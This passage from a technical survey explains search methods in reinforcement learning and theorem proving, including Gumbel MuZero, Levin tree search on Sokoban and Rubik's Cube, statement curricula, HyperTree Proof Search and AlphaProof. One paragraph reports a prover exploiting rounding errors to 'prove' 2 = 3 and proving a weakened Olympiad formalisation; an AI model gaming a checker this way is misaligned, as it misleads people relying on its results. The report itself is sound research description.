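This helps even if the search visits only A and B. Both have a value of 0, while the policy's average value is 0.2, so C gets a completed value of 0.2. If σ multiplies values by 5, roughly the scale used for Atari video games, C's target probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40 because A and B are below that average.

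Danihelka and colleagues prove that this target is also an improvement if the action values and v are both correct. In practice v must be estimated too, so they combine the value network's prediction with the average value of the visited actions, which worked better than the prediction alone.

### How little search is enough

On 9×9 Go, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. On Ms. Pac-Man, ordinary MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and the Gumbel version again needed only 2. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel versions did at least as well as the originals on full-size Go and chess. Each training step on 9×9 Go was also 11.3 times faster with 16 simulations than with 200, and 24.3 times faster with 4, as long as the hardware for updating the network could keep up.

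Training with a larger search still improves the player more per self-play game. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) compares AlphaZero trained with 200 simulations to Gumbel AlphaZero trained with 2 or 16, on 9×9 Go and Othello. After the same number of training steps, AlphaZero was stronger in both games. But one round of training in Othello took 379 seconds with 200 simulations and 23 seconds with 2. With equal training time in Othello, Gumbel AlphaZero with 2 simulations played about as well as AlphaZero.

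Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that search helps more later in training. They tried starting Gumbel AlphaZero at 2 simulations and raising the number to 200 by the end, with the same total as a constant 16. In both board games, the rising schedule was behind for most of the run and ahead at the end. In Othello, the player gained 276 Elo in the last sixth of training, when the searches became large. Wu and colleagues point out that planning with inaccurate values can make decisions worse, so it is better to save simulations until the values improve. In Atari, however, the rising schedule beat the constant number in only 25 of 57 games.

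The method has also spread to other tasks. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied a variant for games of chance to a single-player puzzle in *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle*. With the classic rules, it averaged 6,544 points out of a possible 6,750. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) applies Gumbel sampling and Sequential Halving to language models that solve problems in written steps. An earlier AlphaZero-like search for such models got worse at large budgets on both grade-school arithmetic and a puzzle about making 24 from given numbers. With the two changes, performance could improve as the budget grew. So poor allocation of simulations can harm large searches too.

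### The cost of a tiny prior

In the three-move example, PUCT needed only two extra simulations to find the winning move. It takes much longer when the prior is very small. In the earlier case, an untried action had a prior of 0.001 and a wrong branch kept looking better by 0.5. With an exploration constant of 1.25, PUCT first visits that action after about 160,000 simulations, while sampling from the prior would draw it after about 1,000 attempts on average. If the prior were ten times smaller, PUCT would take a hundred times longer, but sampling would take only ten times longer.

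An exploration constant that grows with the number of visits reduces the simulations needed to about 44,000 at the usual settings. Grill and colleagues also analyse UCT, an older search rule, with a prior added. Its bonus for an unvisited action is c · √(P · log N), where P is the prior, and in this example the bonus would need e¹⁶⁰ simulations to reach 0.5.

PUCT is also deterministic, so if the priors and values don't change, a second search from the same position will miss the same action again. Gumbel sampling can draw different actions in each search. When it samples 16 actions at a time, an action with a prior of 0.001 gets a visit in at least 1.6% of searches. Because values are multiplied by at least 50, a value advantage of 0.14 is then enough to offset the action's low prior.

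An older remedy is the random noise that AlphaGo Zero mixes into the priors at the root. If a quarter of the prior comes from noise and the noise gives the action 0.1, the action's prior rises from 0.001 to about 0.026, and the wait falls to roughly 300 simulations. But Danihelka and colleagues point out that noise doesn't guarantee an improvement, since it can make an already optimal policy worse. Noise at the root also doesn't raise the priors of good actions deeper in the tree.

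Another remedy is to flatten the priors throughout the tree, as AlphaProof does. Taking the square root of each prior and rescaling would raise 0.001 to about 0.03 against a single rival action, which reduces the wait to around 230 simulations. But the search also spends more simulations on actions that correctly had low priors.

### Trusting some values more than others

The guarantee of Danihelka and colleagues assumes correct values, but in a real search, some values come from a single evaluation and others average dozens. Gumbel AlphaZero multiplies them all by the same number, which depends only on the visit count of the most visited action. After 50 visits to one action, it multiplies every value by 100, including the value of an action visited once.

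Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, derive a separate weight for each action from the uncertainty of its value. Their new policy is proportional to

π(a) · exp(w(a) · A(a)), with w(a) = τ² / (β(τ² + σ²(a)))

A(a) is the advantage, the difference between the action's estimated value and the policy's average value. σ²(a) is the variance of the error in that estimate (unrelated to the function σ above), and the search estimates it from the number of visits. The constants τ² and β set how quickly the policy moves towards actions that look better. If the variance were one divided by the number of visits, the values chosen for τ² and β would give a weight of about 7 after one visit and 80 after fifty.

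Separate weights require using the advantage instead of the raw value. Oren and colleagues give an example with two actions worth 1 and 2, which the policy takes with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, so the average value is 1.7. If the worse action has a weight of 10 and the better one a weight of 1, multiplying the raw values by these weights moves nearly all the probability to the worse action, while multiplying the advantages by them moves it to the better one.

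They also added a network output that predicts a value for each action separately. Unvisited actions then no longer share one default value, although the individual predictions are less reliable. In 9×9 Go, with 64 simulations per move and five training runs per version, the new weights alone gave an average lead of 107.8 Elo over Gumbel AlphaZero, and adding the extra output raised the lead to 277. Adding the output to ordinary Gumbel AlphaZero made it weaker, which fits the idea that noisy values help only if the algorithm accounts for the noise.

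In a separate test, Oren and colleagues gave every search method the same trained networks and compared their play in chess and 9×9 Go at 8, 24, 64, 128 and 256 simulations. The new weights combined with the extra output were best at every budget in both games. Without the extra output, the new weights generally matched or beat Gumbel AlphaZero's at 64 simulations or more, but not at 8 or 24. PUCT was the weakest in almost every comparison. They tuned one set of constants at 64 simulations and used it for all budgets, but suggest tuning the constants for the intended budget.

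## Sokoban and Rubik's Cube: search with a guaranteed bound and no value function

A single-player puzzle has no equally weak opponent to beat, so a model may never succeed at it. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a goal square. The player cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a few wrong pushes can make a level unsolvable. If the only reward comes when the last box reaches its goal, a model that never solves a level gets no evidence about which positions were promising, which is what it needs to train a value function.

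*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced Levin tree search (LTS) for problems of this kind. LTS uses a policy but no value function, and it has a proven limit on how long the search can take.

### Depth divided by probability

To expand a node means to generate the states that its actions lead to. LTS keeps a list of the nodes it has generated but not yet expanded, and always expands the one with the lowest cost:

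cost(n) = (d(n) + 1) / π(n)

Here d(n) is the node's depth, the number of actions from the start, and π(n) is the product of the policy's probabilities for those actions. The formula gives 8 for a node three actions deep with probability 0.5 and 10 for a node one action deep with probability 0.2, so LTS expands the deeper node first.

Without the depth term, the search could get stuck. Suppose the policy gives probability 0.5 to entering an endless corridor in which every state allows only one action. Every state in the corridor has probability 0.5, so a search that always expanded the most probable node would never expand a less probable one. In LTS, the depth term ranks each further state in the corridor lower, so the search eventually expands other nodes.

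Orseau and colleagues prove that LTS reaches a solution at depth d with probability π after at most (d + 1)/π expansions. The proof has four steps:

1. Cost rises along every path, because depth grows and probability cannot. When LTS reaches the solution, whose cost is C, it has therefore expanded no node with a cost above C.
2. The expanded nodes form a tree. For each leaf of this tree, the depth plus one is at most C times the leaf's probability.
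3. The path from the root to a leaf contains depth-plus-one nodes, and every expanded node lies on at least one such path. The number of expanded nodes is therefore at most C times the sum of the leaves' probabilities.
4. Each node divides its probability among its children, so the leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1. The total is at most C.

If there are several solutions, the bound holds for the one that takes the least search to find. It applies to any tree and any policy, and *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses it for language models that reason in written steps.

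### What the bound means for rare solutions

For the ten-step proof with a probability of 0.1 per step, the bound is 11/10⁻¹⁰, or 110 billion expansions. Independent sampling needs slightly less, an average of 10 billion attempts of ten steps each, or 100 billion steps. But the bound counts nodes near the root many times, once for each leaf below them. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) derives a tighter bound by adding up 1/π for every node on the path to the solution. This gives 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10¹⁰, or about 11 billion. Tree search saves a factor of about nine over independent sampling because it doesn't repeatedly generate the same opening steps.

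No search can do much better in the worst case without information about partial attempts. Orseau and Lelis (2021), in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, prove that for any policy and any search algorithm, there is a tree on which the algorithm must do nearly as much work as the original bound allows. A better policy helps far more than a better search order. With a probability of 0.3 per step, the tighter bound falls from 11 billion to about 242,000.

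Sampling can also beat LTS when a puzzle has many solutions. If half of the 1,024 paths in a ten-step binary tree are solutions and all paths are equally likely, sampling needs about two attempts, while LTS expands more than a thousand nodes before it reaches a solution.

In 2018, Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search (LTS) on 1,000 generated Sokoban levels with four boxes each. They had trained the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, including a reward for each box on a goal. Sampling one attempt per level from the policy solved 669 levels. Sampling up to 200 attempts per level solved 881, using 5.8 million expansions in total. LTS solved all 1,000 with 6.6 million expansions.

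The two hardest levels accounted for more than half of the LTS total. The policy's probability for a solution is the product of its probabilities for each step, so one step with a near-zero probability can make the search for that solution very long. Mixing 1% uniformly random choice into the policy guaranteed each of the four moves a probability of at least 0.0025 and reduced the total to 5.0 million.

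### The bootstrap loop

LTS can also train a policy from scratch. Orseau and Lelis used a variant of the Bootstrap process, which other researchers had developed for learning heuristics:

1. Search for a solution to every training puzzle, with a limit on the number of expansions.
2. Train the policy on the solutions found. Failed searches contribute nothing.
3. If a full pass solves no new puzzle, double the limit.
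4. Start again with all the puzzles.

The loop is expert iteration with a growing search budget. It needs some puzzles that the search can solve with an untrained policy. In the 2018 experiment, LTS with a uniform policy and up to 100,000 expansions per level solved 88 of the 1,000 levels. A set with a similar range of difficulty therefore provides a first batch of solutions, but a set of only the hardest levels might not.

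The choice of budget matters because every unsolved puzzle uses all of it. According to *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023), the number of puzzles a fixed policy solves usually grows only with the logarithm of the budget. Raising the budget too early wastes computation on puzzles that a better policy would solve with few expansions, and raising it too late leaves the policy without new solutions. The paper's method halves the budget, though never below its starting value, when a pass solves at least a quarter more puzzles than all earlier passes had. Otherwise it raises the budget so that the next pass would take about twice as many expansions in total.

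### Training on the search time itself

The usual way to imitate a solution is to minimise −log π, which makes the solution more probable. But the bound offers a more direct target, the total search time over all solved puzzles:

Σ d(n*) / π(n*)

Here n* is the solution to each puzzle, and leaving out the "+ 1" makes almost no difference. Suppose two puzzles have ten-step solutions with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. Doubling either probability reduces −log π by the same amount, but it saves 50 expansions on the first puzzle and 5,000 on the second. Training to reduce search time therefore concentrates on the puzzle that still takes long to solve.

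Orseau and Lelis use a closely related loss, in which the gradient of −log π is multiplied by the number of expansions the search needed. REINFORCE's average update shrinks as the success probability falls, but their update grows because rarer solutions take longer to find. Their update can grow this way only because the search has already found a solution.

### Bringing a heuristic back

LTS treats two nodes with the same depth and probability alike, even if one is much closer to the goal. Policy-guided heuristic search (PHS), the main contribution of Orseau and Lelis, adds a heuristic h(n), an estimate of how many steps remain. This is a value function under another name. The variant that performed best overall, PHS\*, assumes that the remaining steps will be about as probable as the earlier ones, and estimates the cost of the finished solution:

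(g + h) / π^(1 + h/g)

where g is the number of steps so far. Take two nodes five steps deep, each with probability 10⁻⁵. If the heuristic predicts five more steps for one and two for the other, their estimated costs are 100 billion and 70 million.

Orseau and Lelis trained several search methods with the bootstrap loop for seven days each. They used a 5×5 sliding-tile puzzle, a path-drawing puzzle from the video game *The Witness*, and Sokoban. The table shows how many of 1,000 test puzzles each method solved, with the average number of expansions per solved puzzle in brackets. Weighted A\* is a classic search that adds the steps taken so far to a multiple of the heuristic.

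| Method | What it uses | Sokoban | The Witness | Sliding tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUCT | Policy and heuristic | 229 (10,021) | 1,000 (4,212) | 0 |
| LTS | Policy | 1,000 (2,640) | 1,000 (520) | 9 (39,006) |
| Weighted A\* | Heuristic | 1,000 (3,729) | 999 (18,345) | 1,000 (1,990) |
| PHS\* | Policy and heuristic | 1,000 (1,522) | 1,000 (782) | 1,000 (2,867) |

The heuristic was decisive on the sliding tiles and helped in Sokoban, but not in *The Witness*, where Orseau and Lelis found that a good heuristic was hard to learn. PUCT did badly partly because it has to walk down from the root for every expansion, while the other methods take the next node from a sorted list. It is also designed for games with opponents or chance. Their version of PUCT never committed to a move before finding a full solution, so these results don't rule out MCTS for puzzles in general.

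### Rubik's Cube in 498 expansions

LTS had failed on the sliding tiles because of its policy. In 2023, Orseau and colleagues replaced the neural network with many small tables of move probabilities, each covering only a small part of the puzzle. The policy multiplies the tables' predictions together, so a very low probability in one table rules out a move. The search-time loss is convex for this kind of policy, so training can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. With these tables, LTS solved every sliding-tile test puzzle and all 3,332 levels of a hard Sokoban set, on which an earlier combination of LTS and a neural network had reached 94%.

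For the Rubik's Cube, nearly every table covered just two of the cube's small pieces. The researchers generated training cubes in sets of 100,000 by scrambling a solved cube. The first set used at most five moves per cube, and the limit rose by five with each set until it reached 50. The short scrambles gave the policy cubes it could solve from the start, which random cubes would not have done. At each stage listed in the table, LTS solved all 1,000 fully scrambled test cubes.

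| Training cubes so far | Average expansions | Average solution length |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 247,862 | 39.8 moves |
| 400,000 | 20,648 | 53.3 moves |
| 5 million | 498 | 81.7 moves |

The policy in the first row had seen only cubes scrambled with at most 15 moves. Search made up for the policy's limitations, and further training then cut the amount of search needed about 500-fold. The solutions also doubled in length, because the loss favours solutions that are easy to find over short ones.

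DeepCubeA, an earlier system that combined a neural network with Weighted A\*, needed about 600,000 expansions per cube, but its solutions averaged only 21.5 moves. It aimed for nearly shortest solutions, so the two systems had different goals.

### Building a curriculum out of one hard puzzle

When no easier puzzles are available, it may be possible to make them from the hard one. Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020), in *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took six Sokoban levels that four specialised solvers had failed to solve within the usual ten-minute limit. For each level, they kept the walls and trained first on two of the boxes and two of the goals, chosen at random. When the success rate stopped improving, they moved on to three boxes, and so on up to the full level. Their AlphaZero-style MCTS used a value function and ran 1,600 simulations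 before choosing each push.

With a limit of 24 hours, the program solved four of the six levels, in 9 to 23 hours each. Sokolution, a leading specialised solver, solved one of the six with the same limit. On a level with 16 boxes, the network could solve the full puzzle after training on 13 boxes. But as it learned to handle more boxes, it got worse at levels with few boxes.

Their second paper, *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (Feng, Gomes and Selman, 2021), covers all 225 levels that the four solvers had failed to solve in a large collection. Training on randomly drawn smaller versions of each level solved 30 of the 225, with a limit of 12 hours on five GPUs per level. Adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states and using a network better suited to varied layouts raised the number solved to 72.

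Choosing the practice puzzles more carefully raised it to 115. For each puzzle, the program keeps a running average of past results, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It gives priority to puzzles whose latest result differs most from that average. The difference is zero for a puzzle it always solves or always fails, just as a GRPO group with identical results gives no learning signal.

A single network trained on all 225 levels together solved 146. Adding 3,137 other levels from the collection, without their solutions, brought the total to 179. One of the newly solved levels took 210 steps. Feng and colleagues estimate from shorter versions of this level that Sokolution would have needed almost two years to solve it.

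### Clues about partial progress

The worst-case limit on search applies only when nothing distinguishes a good partial attempt from a bad one. Even unreliable clues can help a lot, as Orseau and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper. Their algorithm, √LTS (pronounced "root-LTS"), in effect starts a new Levin tree search from every node it visits and divides its effort among these searches by weight. A component called the rerooter sets the weights, for example by giving more weight to nodes where the search seems to have made progress.

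Suppose a clue marks the correct state halfway through the ten-step proof. Finding each five-step half takes at most about 111,000 expansions. If the search divides its effort equally between the root and the clue, the bound for the whole proof is about 222,000, compared with 11 billion for LTS. With 99 misleading clues as well, the bound rises to about 11 million, still a thousand times less than without clues, though too many misleading clues would remove the benefit.

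The 2024 paper left open where the weights should come from. Tuero, Buro and colleagues tried two sources in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026). One, a learned heuristic, gives more weight to nodes that seem closer to the goal. The other groups connected states into clusters and gives more weight to clusters that the search has barely explored, such as a room it has just entered. A hybrid adds the two weights.

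In bootstrap training, the hybrid learned with substantially less search than plain LTS on all four kinds of puzzle tested. The benefit after training varied. On a crafting game, the hybrid needed an average of 1,348 expansions per test puzzle and LTS needed 306,224. In Sokoban the figures were 1,736 and 1,914, and Weighted A\* beat both with 1,201. Tuero and colleagues suspect that Sokoban's states don't divide as clearly into clusters.

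They also compared rerooting with the method of *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025), which trains a network to generate intermediate states to aim for. That method can also learn from failed searches, so it doesn't have to wait for a first solution. But it struggled in a game about collecting diamonds when the researchers filled more of the map with irrelevant dirt. With 30% dirt, it had solved 11 of 10,000 training puzzles after 278 hours of computing time, while √LTS with the heuristic weights solved 9,996 in about eight hours. Tuero and colleagues think the subgoal network used its capacity to reproduce the dirt instead of the keys and diamonds.

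## Early theorem provers: statement curricula and HyperTree Proof Search

Proving a formal statement is like solving a Sokoban level in that only a finished solution earns a reward. But Sokoban has four moves, while a Lean tactic can contain any mathematical expression, including one that appears nowhere in the problem. In an example OpenAI gives from a school competition, the task is to prove that ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!) / n! is a perfect square for every n ≥ 9. The model's proof starts with the tactic `use n + 1`, which proposes n + 1 as the square root, and the remaining tactics only check the algebra. The policy therefore has to be a language model, which can write such expressions.

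Two systems from 2022 trained policies of this kind with expert iteration. Their scores on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition-style problems, are now far out of date. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) cites a score of 99.6% on the benchmark's test half for a 2025 prover. The two systems are still useful because their developers measured what search and training each contribute.

### Turning proofs into training data

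In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a language model with 774 million parameters, first on web text and mathematics, and then on tactics from human proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library.

Their prover uses best-first search. It repeatedly picks the most promising Lean state it has not yet expanded, samples eight tactics from the policy, and adds the resulting states to the search tree. It stops when it finds a proof or after 512 expansions. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes the simplest way to rank states, which is by the total log probability of the tactics that led to them. This is Levin tree search without the depth term.

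Polu and colleagues used that ranking only to collect a first set of proofs, from which they trained a value function. The function sorts goals into eleven classes by the length of the proof still needed. Class 0 is for goals with no known proof, class 1 for goals that need more than 20 tactics, and class 10 for goals with the shortest proofs. A goal's score is its expected class divided by 10, so a goal with equal chances of being in class 0 and class 10 scores 0.5.

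Each round of the loop then has four steps:

1. Search for a proof of every training statement, usually once.
2. From each successful search, take the tactics in the proof as examples for the policy. Take all the goals visited as examples for the value function, with unproved goals in class 0.
3. Discard the failed searches.
4. Combine the new examples with those from earlier rounds and with the human proofs, remove duplicates, and retrain from the same starting model.

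Polu and colleagues first ran the loop on about 25,000 mathlib statements. The model had already seen human proofs of these, but pass@1 on held-out mathlib statements still rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The share of training statements the model had proved rose from 67.8% to 76.0%, and the average proof length fell from 4.8 to 4.0 tactics.

### Search with and without learning

To test whether the same computation would have been better used on more searches with the original model, Polu and colleagues ran a second loop that never retrained the model. Retraining and collecting training proofs took extra computation, so they also fitted a curve to the search-only results and estimated how many statements that loop would have proved with the same total computation. The loop with retraining was still well ahead, and its lead grew with each round, though the equal-compute results for the search-only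 loop are extrapolated.

The difference was starker on artificial inequalities. A generator combined well-known inequalities, such as Cauchy–Schwarz, into 800 statements at each of seven difficulty levels, numbered 0 to 6. The researchers supplied proofs for 100 other inequalities at level 1 and for none at higher levels. The loop with learning eventually proved six of the 800 statements at level 6, while the search-only loop proved none in more than 6,000 searches at that level.

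### Why the difficulty has to vary

The ten-step proof from the start of this report shows why easier statements matter. The table gives the average number of complete attempts per proof, by proof length.

| Chance of the right tactic at each step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 billion |
| 0.3 | 11 | 123 | 170,000 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 8 | 165 |

With 1,000 attempts per statement, a policy with a 0.1 chance of getting each step right will prove most of the two-step statements. If training on those proofs raises the chance to 0.3, the policy can prove four-step statements, and training on those might raise it to 0.6, which is enough for ten-step statements. The chance could stall at 0.3 if the set had no four-step statements, and it would never rise from 0.1 if the set had only ten-step statements, because the policy would find no proofs to train on.

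In self-play, the improving opponent provides this gradual increase in difficulty. Polu and colleagues replaced the opponent with a set of statements of varied difficulty, and called the method statement curriculum learning. The statements don't have to come with proofs, so they take much less work to prepare.

To prepare the model for miniF2F, Polu and colleagues formalised 327 exercises by hand, mostly from two competition-training textbooks. They added these to the mathlib statements and the inequalities, and ran eight searches per exercise in each round. The loop proved only 100 of the 327. They suggest that the set lacked density, meaning the gaps in difficulty between exercises were too large.

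### What the miniF2F scores measure

OpenAI announced the result as a rise from 29.3% to 41.2% after eight iterations. Both figures are pass@8 on the validation half of miniF2F, but the 29.3% comes from an earlier model with a smaller search. The paper's results can be used to separate the effect of the iterations from the effects of the model and search changes.

| Version | Validation half, pass@8 |
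|---|---|
| Earlier model | 29.3% |
| New pretraining and a newer mathlib, same search budget | 31.8% |
| Larger search | 33.6% |
| Value function and a first round of training on its own proofs | 35.5% |
| Eight further rounds on mathlib only | 38.3% |
| Eight further rounds on the full curriculum (separate run) | 41.2% |

The eight rounds on the full curriculum therefore account for 5.7 of the 11.9 points.

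Later papers usually quote 36.6% for the same final model. This is its pass@64 on the test half, which was harder for it. The corresponding score before the eight rounds was 33.6%, so the gain was about seven problems out of 244.

Before the eight rounds of training, the model solved 41.2% of the validation half with 64 attempts per problem. After training, it reached the same score with eight attempts. The full run took about 2,000 days of computation on one A100, an Nvidia graphics processor, and a single search takes about 0.1 hours. At 56 fewer searches per problem, the model would have to attempt about 8,600 problems to save as much computation as the training used. A better reason for training is that it can let the model prove statements that more searching would not. Only the model trained on the full curriculum solved the two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad,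 although the formal version of one was much weaker than the original.

### Why subgoals should be separate

Polu and colleagues' prover treats a Lean state as a single node, even if the state contains several goals. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives each goal its own node where possible.

"HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving" gives the example of proving that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k. The tactic `induction k` splits this statement into two subgoals, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. In an AND–OR tree, the choice between `induction k` and other tactics is an OR, because one tactic that leads to a proof is enough. The two subgoals form an AND, because both must be proved.

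Suppose an attempt at either subgoal succeeds with probability p, independently of the other. Each subgoal takes 1/p attempts on average, so proving them separately takes

2/p attempts.

An attempt that has to prove both at once succeeds with probability p², so proving them jointly takes

1/p² attempts.

If p = 0.01, that is 200 attempts compared with 10,000. With m subgoals, the costs are m/p and 1/pᵐ.

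The joint figure applies to complete, independent attempts. A tree search over joint states does better, because it can keep a proof of the first subgoal while it works on the second. But it may repeat its work on the second subgoal for every proof of the first. Kripner and Straka also point out that tactics typically affect only the first goal in the list, so the search can't work on the last goal until it has closed the others, and that work is wasted if the last goal is impossible.

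Some subgoals depend on each other. One way to prove 2 ≤ 5 is to find a number x with 2 ≤ x and x ≤ 5, and Lean lets the prover leave x undecided at first. Choosing x = 7 satisfies the first subgoal but makes the second false. Lample and colleagues detect such shared unknowns and keep the subgoals together.

### How HyperTree Proof Search works

HyperTree Proof Search adapts MCTS to this structure. An ordinary simulation follows one path, so it would have to choose a single subgoal at each split and could neglect one that looks easy but has no proof. Lample and colleagues instead follow every subgoal of each chosen tactic, which is practical because most tactics create only one or two subgoals.

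In Lean, the search chooses tactics with PUCT. Each simulation selects a partial proof that leaves open only goals the search has not yet expanded. Proving all of these goals would complete the proof. The policy then samples tactics for each open goal, and Lean runs them. If Lean rejects every tactic for a goal, or if every accepted tactic leads to a dead end, the search marks the goal as invalid and avoids it. This can be a mistake, since the policy samples at most 48 tactics at a time and may miss one that works.

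The value of a goal estimates the probability that the search can prove it. A proved goal has a value of 1, an invalid goal has a value of 0, and the value function estimates the rest. The search backs up these values by multiplying the values of all the subgoals a tactic creates.

For example, suppose a tactic splits the theorem into A and B. Another tactic then splits A into two subgoals, one already proved and one with an estimated value of 0.1, so A has a value of 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If B has a value of 0.4, this simulation gives the theorem a value of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If the first tactic had one earlier visit with a value of 0.5, its average value falls from 0.5 to 0.27, and PUCT becomes more likely to try a different tactic next.

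Multiplying the subgoals' values is correct only if success on one subgoal is independent of success on the others. If two subgoals each have a value of 0.5 and both depend on the same idea, the search will prove either both or neither. The true probability of proving both is then 0.5, but the product is 0.25.

### Which steps to learn from

AlphaZero trains its policy on the visit counts from every search. Lample and colleagues compared a version of this with training only on steps from finished proofs, using two other systems, Metamath and Equations. Metamath is a formal language whose only rule is substitution, so its proofs are long. Equations is their own environment for proving identities such as sin(2π + x) = sin(x) from elementary rules. The Metamath figures are pass@8, and the Equations figures are the share of identities proved at least once during training.

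| What the policy learns from | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frequently visited goals | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| Shortest proof of the theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| All proofs of every proved goal | 61.2% | 57.2% | 40.6% |
| Shortest proof of every proved goal | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |

Learning from visited goals was the worst choice on Metamath and tied for worst on Equations. One likely reason is that a plausible tactic often creates an unprovable subgoal, whereas a second-best move in Go can still win. A policy trained on visit counts then learns to imitate unproductive searching.

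Choosing the shortest proof helped in every comparison. The first proofs found often contain long detours. For example, the first proof of sin(2π + x) = sin(x) took 353 steps, and the system later found one with 69. In Lean, Lample and colleagues selected the fastest-running proof instead of the shortest, because the model otherwise overused slow automatic tactics.

The value function also learns from failed searches, unlike the one that Polu and colleagues trained. Its target is 1 for proved goals, 0 for invalid ones, and the search's own estimate for other frequently visited goals. Setting the target to 0 for every unproved goal reduced the Equations score from 78.1% to 63.1%, which was worse than using no value function (65.6%). Many unproved goals have proofs, so a target of 0 is too low.

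### Online training and its results

Polu and colleagues retrained their model once per round. Lample and colleagues ran search and training at the same time, and the search machines loaded the latest model every five minutes. On Equations, updating every five minutes led to faster learning and better final results than updating every hour or every six hours.

"HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving" also reports results for a version that never updated the model. Its success rate on the Metamath validation theorems levelled off at 66%, while the version with online training passed 74% after seven days with the same number of attempts. Training used 16 of the 48 graphics processors, so with equal compute the fixed model could have made 50% more attempts. That would hardly have closed the gap, because the fixed model had stopped improving. This result supports the finding of Polu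 and colleagues with less reliance on extrapolation.

The Lean results allow a rough comparison of the two systems:

| System | Training compute (A100-days) | miniF2F test half, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| HyperTree Proof Search, before online training | 50 | 35.3% |
| Polu and colleagues, full curriculum | 2,000 | 36.6% |
| HyperTree Proof Search, one day of online training | 230 | 38.9% |
| HyperTree Proof Search, seven days of online training | 1,620 | 40.6% |

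After one day, the newer system scored higher with about a ninth of the compute. The two systems also differed in their networks, pretraining and artificial training theorems, and Lample and colleagues did not test a version of their search that doesn't split goals. So we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from the AND–OR structure.

Lample and colleagues also report 58.6% on the validation half, but that figure counts every problem the system proved at least once while training on those problems. It isn't comparable with the 47.3% that Polu and colleagues reached at pass@64 without training on the validation problems. After this training, Lample and colleagues' system scored 41.0% on the test half.

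Some of the proofs were valid only because of errors in the environment or the statement. An early version of Equations checked numerical facts with rounded arithmetic. It rounded both exp(−exp(exp(2))) and exp(−exp(exp(3))) to zero, and the model used this to "prove" that 2 = 3. The researchers then restricted these checks to exact arithmetic with fractions. In Lean, the model proved a formal version of an Olympiad problem that was easier than the original because it used natural numbers, for which Lean defines a smaller number minus a larger one as zero.

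### The statements that stayed unproved

During its first day of online training, HyperTree Proof Search attempted each of the 327 curriculum exercises about 250 times on average and proved 110 of them. It proved only 29 more over the next six days. The remaining 188 exercises gave the policy no complete proofs to train on. Failed searches could still train the value function to recognize which goals to avoid, but if every sampled tactic fails, the search doesn't show which tactic the policy should have tried.

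More exercises of intermediate difficulty might have helped, but somebody had to formalise each one. Polu and colleagues note that there is no obvious way in Lean to turn a statement that is too hard into easier ones. Mathlib has many more statements, but they are mostly general theorems and lemmas, with very few exercises. Lample and colleagues expected proof search on the existing collections to produce too little training data in the long term, and proposed generating new theorems automatically. Later systems got most of their statements by machine translation from ordinary mathematical text. Hubert and colleagues produced about 80 million this way for AlphaProof. Kripner and Straka used about 97,000 from a public collection and reached 50.8% on the test half of miniF2F, with roughly one ninetieth of the compute that HyperTree Proof Search used.

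## AlphaProof: search and training on 80 million formal problems

The provers of 2022 ran out of statements they could only just prove, partly because people had to formalise each exercise by hand. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof gets its statements from a language model that translates ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. If search alone doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof runs the training loop again on variants of that problem. In 2024 it proved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students.

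### The network and its reward

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. An encoder reads the current Lean state as text, and a decoder uses the encoder's output to write tactics. The decoder is the policy, and a second output is the value function. Hubert and colleagues first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of computer code and mathematical text, leaving out all Lean code. They then trained it to imitate about 300,000 tactics from human proofs in mathlib. This step took only about 10 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's chips running for a day).

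In reinforcement learning, every tactic earns a reward of −1, so a proof with fewer tactics scores higher. But tactics differ enormously in how much they do. A 2020 IMO problem takes four numbers with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1

AlphaProof proved this with two tactics, which Hubert and colleagues print in their supplement. The first uses the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to show that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². The second calls `nlinarith`, an automatic tactic for nonlinear inequalities, with hints that include the cubes of a − b, b − c and c − d. Choosing the hints is a large part of the work, but the reward counts the whole line as one step. The reward therefore favours proofs with a few dense tactics, and many of AlphaProof's proofs are hard for people to read.

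Like HyperTree Proof Search, AlphaProof keeps independent subgoals in an AND–OR tree. But it takes the value of the hardest subgoal, the one with the longest remaining proof, instead of multiplying the subgoals' values.

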